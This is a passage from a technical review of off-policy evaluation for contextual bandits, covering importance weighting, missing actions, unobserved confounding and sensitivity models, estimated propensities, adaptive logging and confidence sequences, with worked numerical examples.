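Learning without the shift can lead to a much worse policy. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example with rewards between −1 and 0, in which a good policy is worth −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. The bad policy takes unlogged actions 60% of the time. If those actions always earn −1, its IPW estimate omits their contribution of −0.6 and tends to −0.1, the same as the good policy's. A learner may then choose the bad policy however long the log is. In their experiments, moving rewards from between 0 and 1 to between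 −1 and 0 made policies learned from plain IPW estimates much worse.

A doubly robust estimate replaces the missing reward with a prediction. If the model predicts 0.6 for B and 0.9 for C, the estimate tends to 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66. Logged rewards correct the model's errors about B, but not about C. With 10,000 records, the normal lower bound is about 0.64, which is above the true value unless C is worth at least about 0.79. A longer log would make this worse by raising the bound toward 0.66. A safe version predicts the lowest possible reward wherever the logging policy gives an action zero probability, and uses the model everywhere else.

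Subtracting a constant baseline from every reward is a simpler way to reduce noise, and it has a similar effect. With a baseline of 1/2, the estimate is 1/2 plus the average of W(R − 1/2). In the example, it tends to 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.58, as if C earned 0.5. The 2023 Bernstein-type bound from Sakhi and colleagues includes an allowance for bias that covers this. With their propensity cap at 0.1, the allowance is 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10, and subtracting it brings 0.58 back down to 0.48.

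The self-normalised estimate divides by the sum of the weights, so it tends to 0.48/0.80 = 0.60. This treats C as if it earned as much as the policy's other choices. Thomas gives an extreme case in which the policy takes a logged action that earns 1 and an unlogged one that earns 0, each half the time. The estimate then tends to 1, twice the true value.

| Estimate | Reward it in effect gives C | Long-run estimate for the example policy |
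|---|---|---|
| IPW after shifting rewards up by 1 | −1 | 0.28 |
| IPW | 0 | 0.48 |
| IPW with a baseline of 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Self-normalised IPW | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Doubly robust, predicting 0.9 for C | 0.90 | 0.66 |

### Two worlds with the same log

A better estimator can't close the gap. Suppose two worlds are identical except that C always earns 0 in one and always earns 1 in the other. Because the logging policy never takes C, both worlds produce the same distribution of logs, so any procedure that uses only the log produces the same distribution of bounds in both. If C earns 0, the policy is worth 0.48, and a 95% lower bound may exceed 0.48 in at most 5% of logs. The bound must therefore also exceed 0.48 in at most 5% of logs if C earns 1, even though the policy is then worth 0.68.

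Shihab and colleagues use a more extreme version of this argument. The logging policy always takes an action that earns 0, while the target policy always takes a different action that earns −1 in one world and +1 in the other. No procedure valid in both worlds can certify more than −1, the lowest possible reward. If rewards have no known lower limit, no finite lower bound is possible.

An action that the logging policy takes very rarely is almost as much of a problem as one it never takes. Suppose the logging policy took C with probability 0.00001 in the contexts where the new policy wants it. Absolute continuity holds and the IPW estimate is right on average. But a log of 10,000 records contains 2,000 such contexts and, on average, 0.02 records of C, so about 98% of logs have none. The two worlds therefore produce different logs at most 2% of the time, and a valid procedure can report a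 bound above 0.48 in at most about 7% of logs, even when the policy is worth 0.68. Strict positivity is more useful than positivity because it lets us calculate how many records are enough. If ε is 0.1, a few hundred such contexts will almost certainly include many records of C.

To certify a lower bound above the worst case, the analyst has to change the policy, assume a connection between C and something in the log, or collect new data.

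### Changing the policy

The simplest change is to ban unlogged actions. Sachdeva and colleagues set the probabilities of these actions to 0 and rescale the rest to sum to 1. Where a policy takes C with certainty, no probability is left to rescale, so the analyst must choose a substitute. If the substitute is B, the example policy becomes "always B" and its bound rises from 0.428 to 0.543. But if C always earns 1, the ban replaces a policy worth 0.68 with one worth 0.60.

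A ban also makes the policy slower to run, because the system has to work out which actions the logging policy could have taken in each new case. After several rounds of learning, this may mean checking several earlier policies.

A milder restriction allows unlogged actions but limits the missing mass to some value κ. With rewards between 0 and 1, the missing actions then loosen the bound by at most κ. Sachdeva and colleagues enforce the limit by requiring the average importance weight to stay close to 1, which needs only the recorded propensities. Their guarantee for this method is weak on short logs. With 10,000 records and a smallest non-zero propensity of 0.1, the smallest κ it can guarantee with 95% confidence is about 0.27. That figure applies to one policy fixed in advance, and a learner that searches many policies would need a guarantee that holds for all of them at once.

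The researchers compared these methods on logs simulated from an image-classification dataset and a credit-card fraud dataset, setting every logging probability below 0.01 to zero. Banning unlogged actions gave poor policies, probably because the best action was often among those banned. Treating unlogged actions as if they earned the lowest reward did somewhat better but stopped improving as the log grew. Limiting the missing mass and using a doubly robust estimate each did well on both datasets. When they removed input features from the reward model, the doubly robust policies became much worse, while the policies with limited missing mass were unaffected because that method uses no reward model.

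These experiments measured how good the learned policies were, not whether a lower bound on their value was valid. A doubly robust estimate can lead to a good policy if the model's predictions for unlogged actions are good, but the log contains no data to verify those predictions.

### Assuming that similar cases have similar rewards

Sometimes the logging policy took action C in some contexts but not in others. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) uses C's logged rewards to bound its reward in the contexts where the policy didn't take it. The bound assumes that C's average reward is *Lipschitz*, meaning that it differs between two contexts by at most a constant L times the distance between them.

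They split the policy's value into the part from logged actions, which they estimate in the usual way, and the part from unlogged actions. For an unlogged action in context x, the lower bound on its average reward is the highest value of

(estimated reward in x′) − L · (distance from x to x′)

over all contexts x′ in which the logging policy could have taken that action. If this is below the lowest possible reward, the lowest reward takes its place.

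For example, suppose contexts have a score spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the policy takes C when the score is above 0.8. The logging policy took C only at scores up to 0.8, and at 0.8 C earned 0.7 on average. With L = 2, C must be worth at least 0.5 at a score of 0.9 and at least 0.3 at a score of 1. Its average worth over scores above 0.8 is then at least 0.5, so with enough data the bound on the policy's value could rise from 0.48 to 0.58. With L = 5 it could rise only to about 0.53. If the logging policy had never taken C, the assumption would not help.

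Khan and colleagues prove that their bounds are the best possible under the assumption, once the log is long enough. But the error in the estimated bound shrinks slowly, because the method needs accurate reward estimates at particular contexts, not just on average. Halving the error of an ordinary average takes four times as many records. With five context features, halving the error in the bound takes about 128 times as many, and no method can do substantially better. Khan and colleagues leave confidence intervals to future work, so the method doesn't yet give a lower bound with a stated error rate.

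Choosing L is also difficult. Khan and colleagues tested several values on a dataset of yeast proteins with eight features. The logging policy matched the target policy, except that it never took actions the target policy gave a probability below 0.05. The researchers counted an interval as correct if it came within 0.01 of containing the true value. With 10,000 records, the intervals for L = 3 were correct in 97% of samples, compared with 99% for intervals based only on the assumption that rewards lie between 0 and 1. For L = 2, only about 10% were correct. In most samples, the fitted rewards changed too quickly for L = 2, so the method gave no interval.

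With 5,000 records, the same check rejected L = 2 in less than 1% of samples, so with a short log it may fail to detect that L is too small. The check also covers only contexts in which the logging policy could take the action, and rewards might change faster elsewhere. A large L is safer but may limit the rewards very little. At L = 5, knowing the reward in one case places no limit on the reward in another that differs by 0.2 in one yeast feature and agrees in all the others.

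Other assumptions can also give a lower bound when the log never shows an action. For example, a doctor might believe that a treatment's average benefit never falls as a patient's risk score rises. The average benefit among treated patients with low scores is then a lower bound on what it would be for untreated patients with higher scores.

### Trying the missing action

The remaining option is to log C. Researchers often test off-policy methods on a Yahoo news dataset from a system that picked each featured article uniformly at random from a pool. They can use such a log to evaluate any policy for choosing among those articles, but the system had to show many articles its designers could have guessed would do badly. Khan and colleagues note that uniform logging can be too expensive or unethical when some actions are harmful.

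A small amount of exploration is often enough. Suppose the shop collects 10,000 new records, and in the 20% of contexts where the new policy wants C, the logging policy takes C with probability 0.05 and A slightly less often than before. This produces about 100 C records, each with a weight of 20. If C earns 0.6 on average, the estimate for the new policy is 0.60 and, with λ = 0.01, the lower bound rises from 0.428 to 0.538. If C earns nothing and A would have earned 0.55, the shop loses about 55 of roughly 5,550 rewards. If the logging policy took C with probability 0.01 instead, there would be only about 20 C records, but the bound would still be about 0.51.

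*Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) pairs learning from the old log with online learning, in which the system tries actions as it runs. The bounds in the example apply only if this exploration is random, because if the system switched to C in those contexts, the new log would have no records of A or B there.

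## What if unrecorded facts influenced the logged decisions?

Doctors often choose a treatment partly by how ill a patient looks. If nobody records that impression, a comparison of two treatments is also a comparison of healthier and sicker patients, so the results can be misleading even when the log contains thousands of records of each treatment.

The earlier bounds assume *unconfoundedness*, which rules out such influence: given the recorded context, the logged action is independent of the potential rewards. The proof that the IPW estimate is right on average uses this assumption once, to replace E[R(a) | X, A = a] with E[R(a) | X]. The first is the average reward of action a among the cases with context X that received it, which can be estimated from the log. The second is the average among all cases with that context, which determines the policy's value. If the two differ, the earlier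 bounds are still lower bounds, but on a quantity other than the policy's value.

### When the condition holds by design

Software that draws each action at random, with probabilities computed only from the recorded context, meets the condition automatically. If two cases have the same context, only a random number decides which action each receives, and that number is unrelated to how either case would turn out. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, point out that whoever controls the assignment can always make the condition hold in advance. An analyst working with existing hospital records can't do this because the treatments have already been assigned.

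Storing the propensities gives some extra protection against unrecorded facts. If the software used a feature that the log later dropped, but the log kept the probability the software actually used, dividing by that probability still gives an estimate that is right on average. This is because the proof still holds when the missing feature is added to the context.

A randomised trial rules out the influence of unrecorded facts only on the decision it randomised. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) analyse an American job training experiment in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*. The experiment randomly made 9,223 applicants eligible or ineligible for training, but about 23% did not follow their assignment, mostly eligible people who never took part. The log supports a bound on a policy of *offering* training, because chance decided who got the offer. That reasoning does not extend to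 a policy of *giving* people training, because those who took part may have been more motivated or had fewer childcare problems.

### A false certificate

Suppose a hospital's log covers equal numbers of mild and severe patients, but nobody recorded severity.

| | Probability of receiving B | Success with B | Success with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild patients | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Severe patients | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

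Treatment A is better for both groups. "Always A" is worth 0.725 and "always B" is worth 0.60.

An analyst who can't see severity finds that half the patients received B, so the recorded propensity is 0.5 and every B record has a weight of 2. In a typical log of 10,000 records, 4,500 mild patients received B and 4,050 of them recovered, while 500 severe patients received B and 150 recovered. The IPW estimate for "always B" is therefore 2 × 4,200/10,000 = 0.84. For "always A" it is 0.545. B appears better by almost 0.30 but is actually worse by 0.125.

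Hoeffding's inequality gives "always B" a 95% lower bound of about 0.816, far above its true value. With a million records, the bound would be about 0.838. More data pushes the bound further above the true value because the estimate converges to 0.84, and the penalty covers only chance variation around that number.

If the log had contained the probability each doctor actually used, the mild B records would have had a weight of 1.11 and the severe ones a weight of 10. The estimate would then have been 0.60, even without a record of severity.

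Kallus and Zhou describe a case in which the error had large consequences. Observational studies had suggested that hormone therapy after menopause protects against coronary heart disease, and doctors increasingly prescribed it for prevention. The Women's Health Initiative then ran an observational study and a randomised trial side by side. In the observational study, women on the therapy had 40–50% less heart disease. In the trial, the therapy group had so much more heart disease that the researchers stopped that arm early, and prescriptions later fell by 80%.

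No statistical test on the log can detect the problem, because a second hospital without it could produce logs with exactly the same distribution as the first. In that second hospital, all patients are alike, doctors choose the treatment by coin toss, and B succeeds 84% of the time and A 54.5%. Unconfoundedness holds there, and "always B" really is worth 0.84.

Even without any assumption about how doctors chose, we can use the log to limit the possible value of "always B". Half the patients received B and 84% of them recovered, so 42% of all patients recovered with B. These patients would also have received B under the policy. We don't know how the other half would have done with B, so the policy's value could be anywhere from 0.42 (if none of them had recovered) to 0.92 (if all of them had).

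### Limiting the influence of unrecorded facts

*Sensitivity analysis* looks for a middle ground between assuming unconfoundedness and assuming nothing. The version most common in policy learning is the *marginal sensitivity model*, which Tan introduced in 2006. Let e be the recorded propensity of an action in some context, and let e* be its true propensity once we also take the unrecorded facts into account. The model assumes that

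1/Γ ≤ [ e*/(1 − e*) ] / [ e/(1 − e) ] ≤ Γ

for a number Γ of at least 1. In words, the unrecorded facts can multiply or divide the odds of receiving the action by at most Γ. Setting Γ = 1 gives unconfoundedness. In the hospital, the recorded odds of B are 1 to 1, while the true odds are 9 to 1 for mild patients and 1 to 9 for severe ones, so the model holds if Γ is at least 9.

With two treatments, this implies by Bayes' rule that any type of patient is at most Γ times as common among those who received B as among those who received A, and vice versa. Mild patients, for instance, make up 90% of the B group and 10% of the A group, a ratio of 9. So if the A group had been given B, they would have recovered at least 1/Γ times as often as the B group did and failed at most Γ times as often.

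In the worst case with Γ = 9, the A group would recover with B only 9.3% of the time (0.84/9). The value of "always B" is therefore at least 0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × 0.093 = 0.467. With Γ = 2, the limit on failures gives the tighter bound. At most 32% of the A group would fail to recover with B, so the value is at least 0.42 + 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.76. These bounds are *sharp*, meaning that for each one, some hospital consistent with both the log and Γ has exactly that value.

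| Γ | Sharp lower bound for "always B" | Lower bound if weights are only normalised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.840 |
| 2 | 0.760 | 0.724 |
| 4 | 0.600 | 0.568 |
| 9 | 0.467 | 0.368 |
| No limit | 0.420 | 0 |

The sharp bound is already correct at Γ = 4, although severity changes the odds by a factor of 9. Severity only partly predicts who recovers, so recovery under B is less closely tied to the doctors' choices than severity is.

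### Why normalised weights give a looser bound

The last column follows the method of Kallus and Zhou, who were among the first to use this model for learning policies. Their method works with importance weights. A record with recorded propensity e has a true inverse propensity between

1 + (1/e − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ(1/e − 1),

which for the hospital at Γ = 9 means between 1.11 and 10. The method searches this range for the weights that make the policy look worst, and divides by the sum of the weights, as in the self-normalised estimate. The search is fast because the worst weights have a simple form. After sorting the records by how much they favour the policy, it gives those on one side of a cut-off the highest permitted weight and those on the other side the lowest.

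In the hospital, each B patient who recovered gets a weight of 1.11 and each who did not recover gets 10. The recovered patients contribute 0.467 to the total weight and the others contribute 0.8, so the result is 0.467/1.267 = 0.368. This is lower than the 0.42 obtained without any assumption.

True weights must average exactly 1 over the whole log, counting A records as zero, but these average 1.267. Dividing by their sum corrects the average but pushes individual weights outside the permitted range. The recovered patients get a weight of 0.88, which would require a propensity of 1.14, and a probability can't exceed 1. The sharp bound considers only weights that are within range and average 1, so the failures can have a weight of at most 6.67.

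When the log contains several contexts, the sharp bound requires the weights to average 1 within each context. Jin, Xu and colleagues show that, for rewards on a continuous scale, the solution again has a cut-off. The worst 1/(1 + Γ) of the rewards for an action in each context (the worst tenth when Γ = 9) receive the highest permitted weight, and the rest receive the lowest. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) derives the corresponding bounds for more than two treatments.

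The analyst must then estimate that cut-off in every context, along with the propensities and the average reward on each side of it. Both papers use a correction like the one in a doubly robust estimate, so that small errors in these quantities have little effect on the final estimate. Hess and colleagues prove that their estimate is efficient, meaning that it has the lowest possible variance in large samples for an estimate of this kind.

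### Which guarantees hold for a finite log

The table describes what an analyst could conclude from unlimited data. With a real log, the analyst must also allow for chance.

For a policy fixed in advance, a lower bound is easy to compute when the recorded propensities are known exactly. Since rewards are never negative, giving every record the lowest weight that Γ permits can only lower the expected estimate. In the hospital example at Γ = 9, this means raising the propensity of B from 0.5 to 0.9. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a 95% lower bound of 0.453 from 10,000 records, which is valid if Γ is large enough. Since only the propensities change, union bounds, held-out tests and PAC-Bayes apply as before. However, this bound is looser than the sharp bound when Γ is small. At Γ = 2, it tends to 0.63 instead of 0.76 as the number of records grows.

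Allowing for confounding lowers estimates and bounds much more when propensities are small. Suppose doctors had produced the log in the running example, where only a tenth of cases received B. Allowing for Γ = 2 would lower the long-run estimate for "always B" from 0.60 to 0.33 and the logarithmic smoothing bound from 0.543 to about 0.29. The drops are this large because the assumption has to cover the nine-tenths of cases that did not receive B.

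Kallus and Zhou prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a learned policy's true improvement over a baseline is at least its estimated worst-case improvement minus an error term. This finite-sample guarantee assumes that the recorded propensities are known, that Γ is large enough and that the *true* propensities never fall below some constant. If that constant is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, the error term for 10,000 records is above 1 even before adding the part that depends on the policy class, so the guarantee is uninformative. Getting the error term below 0.05 would take more than 4 million records.

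Hess and colleagues state a bound with explicit constants that appears to hold for any log length, but they introduce it as an asymptotic guarantee, and their proof treats the estimated propensities and cut-offs as exact. Even if we accept the formula, the error term is about 1.4 for 10,000 records at Γ = 9. Jin, Xu and colleagues present their guarantees as asymptotic. They show that, for a fixed policy class, the learned policy approaches the best worst-case policy at a rate of 1/√n, but they don't give a lower bound with a stated error rate for a particular log.

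### Choosing Γ

An analyst can't learn Γ from the log, because the two hospitals have identical logs but one needs Γ = 9 and the other only Γ = 1. The analyst has to choose a value using outside knowledge, and the resulting certificate holds only if that value is large enough.

Recorded facts can help an analyst judge how strongly unrecorded ones might have influenced treatment. Jin, Xu and colleagues, following Hsu and Small, remove each recorded variable in turn and measure how much the estimated odds of treatment change. If age changes the odds by a factor of 2, the analyst can ask whether anything unrecorded is likely to matter more than age. This method gave Γ = 3.6 in their study of Head Start, an American preschool programme. In the job-training study, they used the random offer of eligibility to get separate bounds on the effect of training. They then chose the smallest Γ at which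 the model's bounds were at least as cautious as these for 80% of participants, which was 2.5 or 4.5 depending on the quantity compared.

Another approach, which Hess and colleagues describe, is to search for the smallest Γ at which the range of possible effects includes zero and the conclusion no longer holds. In the hospital example, the lower bound for "always B" stays above the upper bound for "always A" until Γ reaches about 2.8. A careful analyst would therefore report that B looks better unless some unrecorded fact changes the odds of treatment by a factor of 2.8 or more. A doctor who knew how strongly severity had influenced the choice of treatment would see that this finding could be wrong.

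Choosing the Γ that gives the best policy does not reveal the true Γ either. Hess and colleagues added artificial confounding to data from a randomised stroke trial with four treatments. They deleted 60% of the untreated patients with above-average blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average blood pressure, then removed blood pressure from the records. If the four groups were originally equal in size, this changes the odds of treatment by a factor of about 2. Yet they got their best policy by setting Γ = 24.

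### Worst-case value or worst-case improvement

Jin, Xu and colleagues compare two goals for a learner that allows for confounding, maximising the worst-case value and maximising the worst-case *improvement* over a baseline. The two goals lead to the same policy when there is no confounding, but to different policies in the hospital.

At Γ = 9, the lower bounds are 0.467 for "always B" and 0.303 for "always A", so maximising the worst-case value selects B. It selects B at every other Γ too, although A is better. Both bounds are correct, but the one for A is further below the policy's true value. If "always A" is the baseline, the second goal requires the lower bound for B to exceed the *upper* bound for A, which is 0.747. The learner therefore keeps A, but it would keep B if "always B" were the baseline.

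Current practice is an especially useful baseline because its value is the average reward in the log, whether or not there is confounding. In the hospital that average is 0.6925. Switching to "always B" is justified only if that policy's lower bound is higher, which again requires Γ to be below about 2.8. In an extension of the job-training study, Jin, Xu and colleagues let the learner leave the decision to the applicants, as in the log. The learned policy put 93.5% of applicants into training at Γ = 1, but at Γ = 1.5 it left the decision to 98.5% of them.

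The bound on improvement should also exclude cases that both policies treat alike, since switching policies changes nothing for them. Jin, Xu and colleagues use a formula that does this. Hess and colleagues bound the two policies' values separately and subtract, so their bound allows for uncertainty about every case, even if the policies differ in only a few.

In simulations with two treatments, Hess and colleagues measured how much each learned policy improved on choosing at random. They gave the robust methods the correct Γ.

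| True Γ | Plain IPW | Kallus and Zhou | Hess and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

Ignoring the confounding gave the best policy when the confounding was mild and a nearly worthless one when it was strong. These are average results for learned policies on one artificial problem, so they do not show how often a lower bound would fail.

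### When the propensities are estimated

When a log lacks propensities, the analyst has to estimate them, typically with a model that predicts the treatment from the recorded context. The earlier finite-sample proofs require known weights, so they don't apply to estimated ones, even if unconfoundedness holds.

Propensity estimates are dangerous when they are too low. If the model estimates a propensity of 0.09 where the truth is 0.10, every weight is 11% too large. In the running example, this raises the estimate for "always B" from 0.60 to 0.667 and the logarithmic smoothing bound from 0.543 to 0.604. If the policy is worth 0.60, the bound is now above its true value and the certificate is false. As with confounding, a longer log does not help if the model keeps making the same error.

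Strict positivity therefore matters more here than when the propensities are known. Underestimating the propensity by one percentage point inflates the weight by 2% if the true propensity is 0.5, but doubles it if the true propensity is 0.02. Logarithmic smoothing and implicit exploration can handle tiny propensities if the logged values are correct, but neither method detects when a large weight is wrong.

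When there are only a few distinct contexts, the analyst can restore a finite-sample guarantee by deliberately overestimating the propensities. The running example has effectively one context, and 1,000 of its 10,000 records are B records. An exact binomial calculation gives an upper bound of about 0.106 on the propensity with 97.5% confidence. Using 0.106 instead of 0.10, and giving the other half of δ to the reward bound, lowers the certificate from 0.543 to about 0.505. With many continuous features, this doesn't work without further assumptions, because almost every context occurs only once.

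For the confounding-robust method, Kallus and Zhou bound how much errors in the estimated propensities can change the worst-case result. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 2(Γ + 1/Γ) times the average error in the inverse propensities. At Γ = 9, an average error of 0.1 could change the result by as much as 1.8. The analyst can't calculate this bound because it depends on the true propensities. The corrected estimates from Jin, Xu and colleagues are less sensitive to these errors. Their propensity model may converge as slowly as n to the power −1/4 without affecting the large-sample results, so the analyst can use flexible machine-learning models. But the analyst can't determine from this rate how large the error is in a particular log.

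Errors in an estimated logging policy do less harm in a PAC-Bayes prior. London and Sandler prove a bound for an analyst who doesn't know the logging policy's parameters and estimates them from the log to centre the prior. Because the prior can't depend on the log, the proof instead centres it on the *average* estimate over all possible logs, which is fixed, and adds an allowance for the distance between that average and the estimate from this log. A poor estimate makes the bound looser but not false. However, the bound still uses recorded propensities in the weights. London and Sandler note that estimated propensities may work in practice, but that they can't guarantee this without assumptions about the true logging policy.

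### One version of each action, and no interference

The first line of the identification proof also assumes that the recorded reward R equals the potential reward R(A). Kallus and Zhou split this assumption, which statisticians call the *stable unit treatment value assumption*, into two parts.

The first assumption is that each action has one version, or at least that the mix of versions stays the same. If action B is an operation that only experienced surgeons performed while the log was being collected, the recorded rewards for B come only from their patients. A policy that sends every patient for surgery may need less experienced surgeons, and the log has no data on how their patients would do.

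The second assumption is that one case's action doesn't affect another case's reward. When it does, the problem is called *interference*. Suppose a reward in the running example is a sale, and the shop has only 3,000 units of B for every 10,000 visitors. The log shows 600 sales of B from 1,000 visitors, so stock never ran out. "Always B" would need about 6,000 units for every 10,000 visitors, but only 3,000 are available, so its value is at most 0.30. The bound of 0.543 is then false, even if software chose every product at random and recorded the exact propensities. Vaccines are a common example in medicine, because vaccinating one person also protects others.

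### A different population

A policy's value can also change when the patient population changes. Suppose a second hospital runs a randomised trial of B on patients like those in the example, half of them severe, and correctly finds that "always B" has a value of about 0.60. If 80% of its future patients are severe, the policy's value will be only 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42.

If the trial recorded severity, the analyst can correct for the change by multiplying mild patients' weights by 0.2/0.5 and severe patients' weights by 0.8/0.5. This again requires absolute continuity, meaning that the trial must include every kind of patient the hospital will treat. The correction also assumes that patients of each kind respond to B as they did in the trial.

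An analyst who doesn't know how the population will change can still allow for a limited change. If at least 90% of future cases resemble the logged ones and the rest could be anything, a lower bound of 0.543 becomes 0.9 × 0.543 = 0.489, because rewards are never negative. Jin, Xu and colleagues point to more elaborate methods that maximise the worst-case value over all populations within a chosen distance of the logged one. As with Γ, the analyst can't determine from the log how large that distance should be.

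## Do the bounds survive adaptive logging, repeated checks and multi-step decisions?

The proofs so far assume that the log is a fixed number of independent records from one unchanging logging policy. Software that learns as it runs breaks these assumptions. If A happens to sell well in the first week, the software shows A more often in the second, so the second week's propensities depend on the first week's rewards.

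### When the logging policy learns

Even a simple average can be biased when an algorithm uses earlier results to decide what to try next. Suppose B succeeds half the time, and an algorithm tries it once, then a second time only if the first try succeeded. In half of all runs the recorded success rate is 0, and in the other half it averages 0.75. The average across all runs is 0.375, although the true rate is 0.5.

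Importance weighting removes this bias. Let μₜ be the logging policy in use for record t, which may depend in any way on the earlier records, and let Wₜ = π(Aₜ | Xₜ)/μₜ(Aₜ | Xₜ). Given the past, μₜ is just an ordinary policy with known probabilities, so the earlier two-line calculation applies to each record separately:

E[ WₜRₜ | past ] = V(π).

Each error WₜRₜ − V(π) therefore has mean zero given everything before it, so the running sum of the errors is a *martingale*, a sequence whose expected next value, given the past, equals its current value.

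The logarithmic smoothing bound holds under adaptive logging without any change, provided the software stores the probability it used for each decision. The proof uses the product of the ratios (1 + λZᵢ)/(1 + λV(π)), where Zᵢ is the weighted reward. Each new ratio has mean 1 given the past, so the product still has mean 1 and Markov's inequality still applies. For example, if the probability of B fell from 0.5 to 0.05 as the software learned, the B records would have weights between 2 and 20, and the analyst would use them in the same formula.

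The same argument covers PAC-Bayes, because the average of such products over a prior is also a martingale. The prior must be fixed before the first record, so if the logging policy came from a learning system, only its original version can serve as the prior. An analyst who prefers a held-out test should choose the policy on earlier records and test it on later ones. With a random split, some records used to choose the policy would come after the test records and depend on them.

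*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) allows contexts and rewards to depend on earlier contexts, but not on earlier actions or rewards. If showing B to one visitor changed what later visitors wanted, the bound would be on the policy's value given what the system had already shown, not on the value the policy would have had if it had run from the start.

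Some learning algorithms cause a more serious problem because they choose actions deterministically. An upper-confidence-bound algorithm, for example, picks the action whose estimated reward plus an allowance for uncertainty is highest. Given the past and the context, that action has a propensity of 1 and every other action has a propensity of 0. Absolute continuity therefore fails at every record where the target policy could have chosen a different action, even if the algorithm tries every action many times during the run.

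If such an algorithm produced the 1,000 B records in the running example, each would have a weight of 1, and the IPW estimate for "always B" would be 600/10,000 = 0.06. A lower bound based on this estimate would still be valid, as it is with any missing action, but it would be useless. Thompson sampling avoids the problem by choosing each action with the probability that it is the best one given the data so far, which gives every action some chance. Waudby-Smith and colleagues note that these probabilities can be hard to compute.

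### Stopping when the bound looks good

An analyst whose bound falls just short of the required threshold will want to collect more data and check again, which raises the error rate of an ordinary bound. The normal 95% bound is too high in 5% of logs when there is one planned check. If the analyst also checks halfway through and stops at the first success, the bound is too high in at least one of the two checks about 8% of the time. With ten evenly spaced checks, the figure is about 17%, and with no limit on the number of checks, the bound is certain to exceed the true value eventually.

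A *confidence sequence* is a series of bounds L₁, L₂, … that all hold together:

Pr( for every t: Lₜ ≤ V(π) ) ≥ 1 − δ.

With a confidence sequence, the analyst can check the bound after every record and stop for any reason. Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021) knew of no earlier confidence sequences for off-policy evaluation when they wrote *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*. They construct theirs as a betting game.

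Imagine a sceptic who starts with $1 and bets against the claim that a policy is worth v. Before each record, the sceptic uses the past to choose a stake λₜ. The record then multiplies the sceptic's wealth by

1 + λₜ( WₜRₜ − v ).

For a lower bound, the sceptic bets that the true value is above v, so λₜ is positive. It must stay below 1/v, or a record with a weighted reward of zero could bankrupt the sceptic.

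If v is the policy's value, the game is fair, so no way of choosing stakes gives an expected profit. By *Ville's inequality*, the probability that the sceptic's wealth *ever* reaches 1/δ dollars is at most δ. For δ = 0.05, quitting on reaching $20 is also a strategy in a fair game, so its average result can't exceed $1 and it can succeed at most one time in twenty. The 95% lower bound at any moment is the smallest v against which the sceptic has not yet reached $20.

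Logarithmic smoothing is a special case. With a constant λ and a stake of λ/(1 + λv), each record multiplies the wealth by (1 + λZₜ)/(1 + λv), which is the ratio from the earlier proof. In the running example with λ = 0.01, a sceptic betting against v = 0.50 ends with about $1,500, one betting against 0.543 with about $20, and one betting against 0.60 with 7 cents. If the rewarded B records had been evenly spaced, the bet against 0.50 would have reached $20 after about 4,100 records, and an analyst who needed only a bound of 0.50 could have stopped there.

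The bound of 0.543 remains valid under constant checking, provided λ stays at 0.01 throughout. Recalculating λ as 1/√n at every look would lose the guarantee. But a fixed λ works best for only one log length. With the same reward rates, λ = 0.01 gives a bound of 0.273 after 1,000 records, while a λ chosen for that length would give 0.429. After 100,000 records, the two bounds are 0.570 and 0.582, and the bound with λ = 0.01 can never rise above about 0.574, however many records are added.

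Stakes that change with the data avoid that ceiling. Waudby-Smith and colleagues suggest setting them from the variance of the earlier records and shrinking them slightly faster than 1/√t. Any stakes within the limits give a valid bound as long as they depend only on earlier records, though poor choices make it looser.

### Reward models and changing values

Doubly robust estimates did not fit logarithmic smoothing because one record could make a huge negative contribution. Waudby-Smith and colleagues solve this by capping the reward model's prediction for each action at k divided by that action's weight, so no contribution can be below −k. The estimate stays unbiased because it adds and subtracts the same capped predictions. For "always B" with k = 1, a prediction of 0.6 becomes 0.1, so an unrewarded B record contributes 0.1 − 10 × 0.1 = −0.9 instead of −5.4. However, stakes must stay below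 1/(v + k). In simulations with predictable rewards, a larger k therefore gave wider intervals at first and narrower ones later.

These betting bounds also assume that the policy's value stays constant. In another simulation, the value changed abruptly after 1,000 records, and the betting intervals stopped containing the average value so far. Varying the stakes gives some periods more weight than others, so the bound no longer applies to the plain average. The paper derives a second kind of confidence sequence that covers this average however the value drifts. Logarithmic smoothing with a constant λ also covers it, because ln(1 + λv) is concave in v. Even a correct bound on the average so far may be a poor guide to next month's value.

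### Replacing a live policy as soon as the evidence allows

Karampatziakis and colleagues apply confidence sequences to what they call *gated deployment*. The current policy runs and collects data, and a new policy replaces it as soon as the lower bound on the new policy's value minus the current one's rises above zero.

Their example used handwritten digits, with a reward for naming the digit correctly. The current policy was a simple classifier with enough random exploration to give every answer a probability of at least 0.01. The new policy was a stronger classifier, better by about 0.17. At 99% confidence, the off-policy bound needed 657 records to show that the new policy was better. An A/B test, which splits live traffic between the two policies, needed 440 records, 220 for each. The A/B test needed fewer because its rewards need no weighting. But it would have run the new policy on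 220 cases even if that policy had been worse, and the off-policy method would not have run it at all.

The paper's main method places a second bet, on W − 1. The true average weight is 1, so an average well above 1 means that too many matching records arrived by chance. The second bet corrects for some of that noise, much as a self-normalised estimate does. In 1,000 simulated sequences of 100,000 records, with weights of up to 100, the share of intervals containing the true value approached the intended 95% from above. Without the second bet, the intervals were more conservative than necessary.

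Unlike the simpler game, the second bet requires a known maximum weight and, even for a lower bound, absolute continuity. Absolute continuity is needed because missing actions bring the average weight below 1, so a sceptic who bets on low weights can make money even when v is correct.

### Finding the best policy while data arrive

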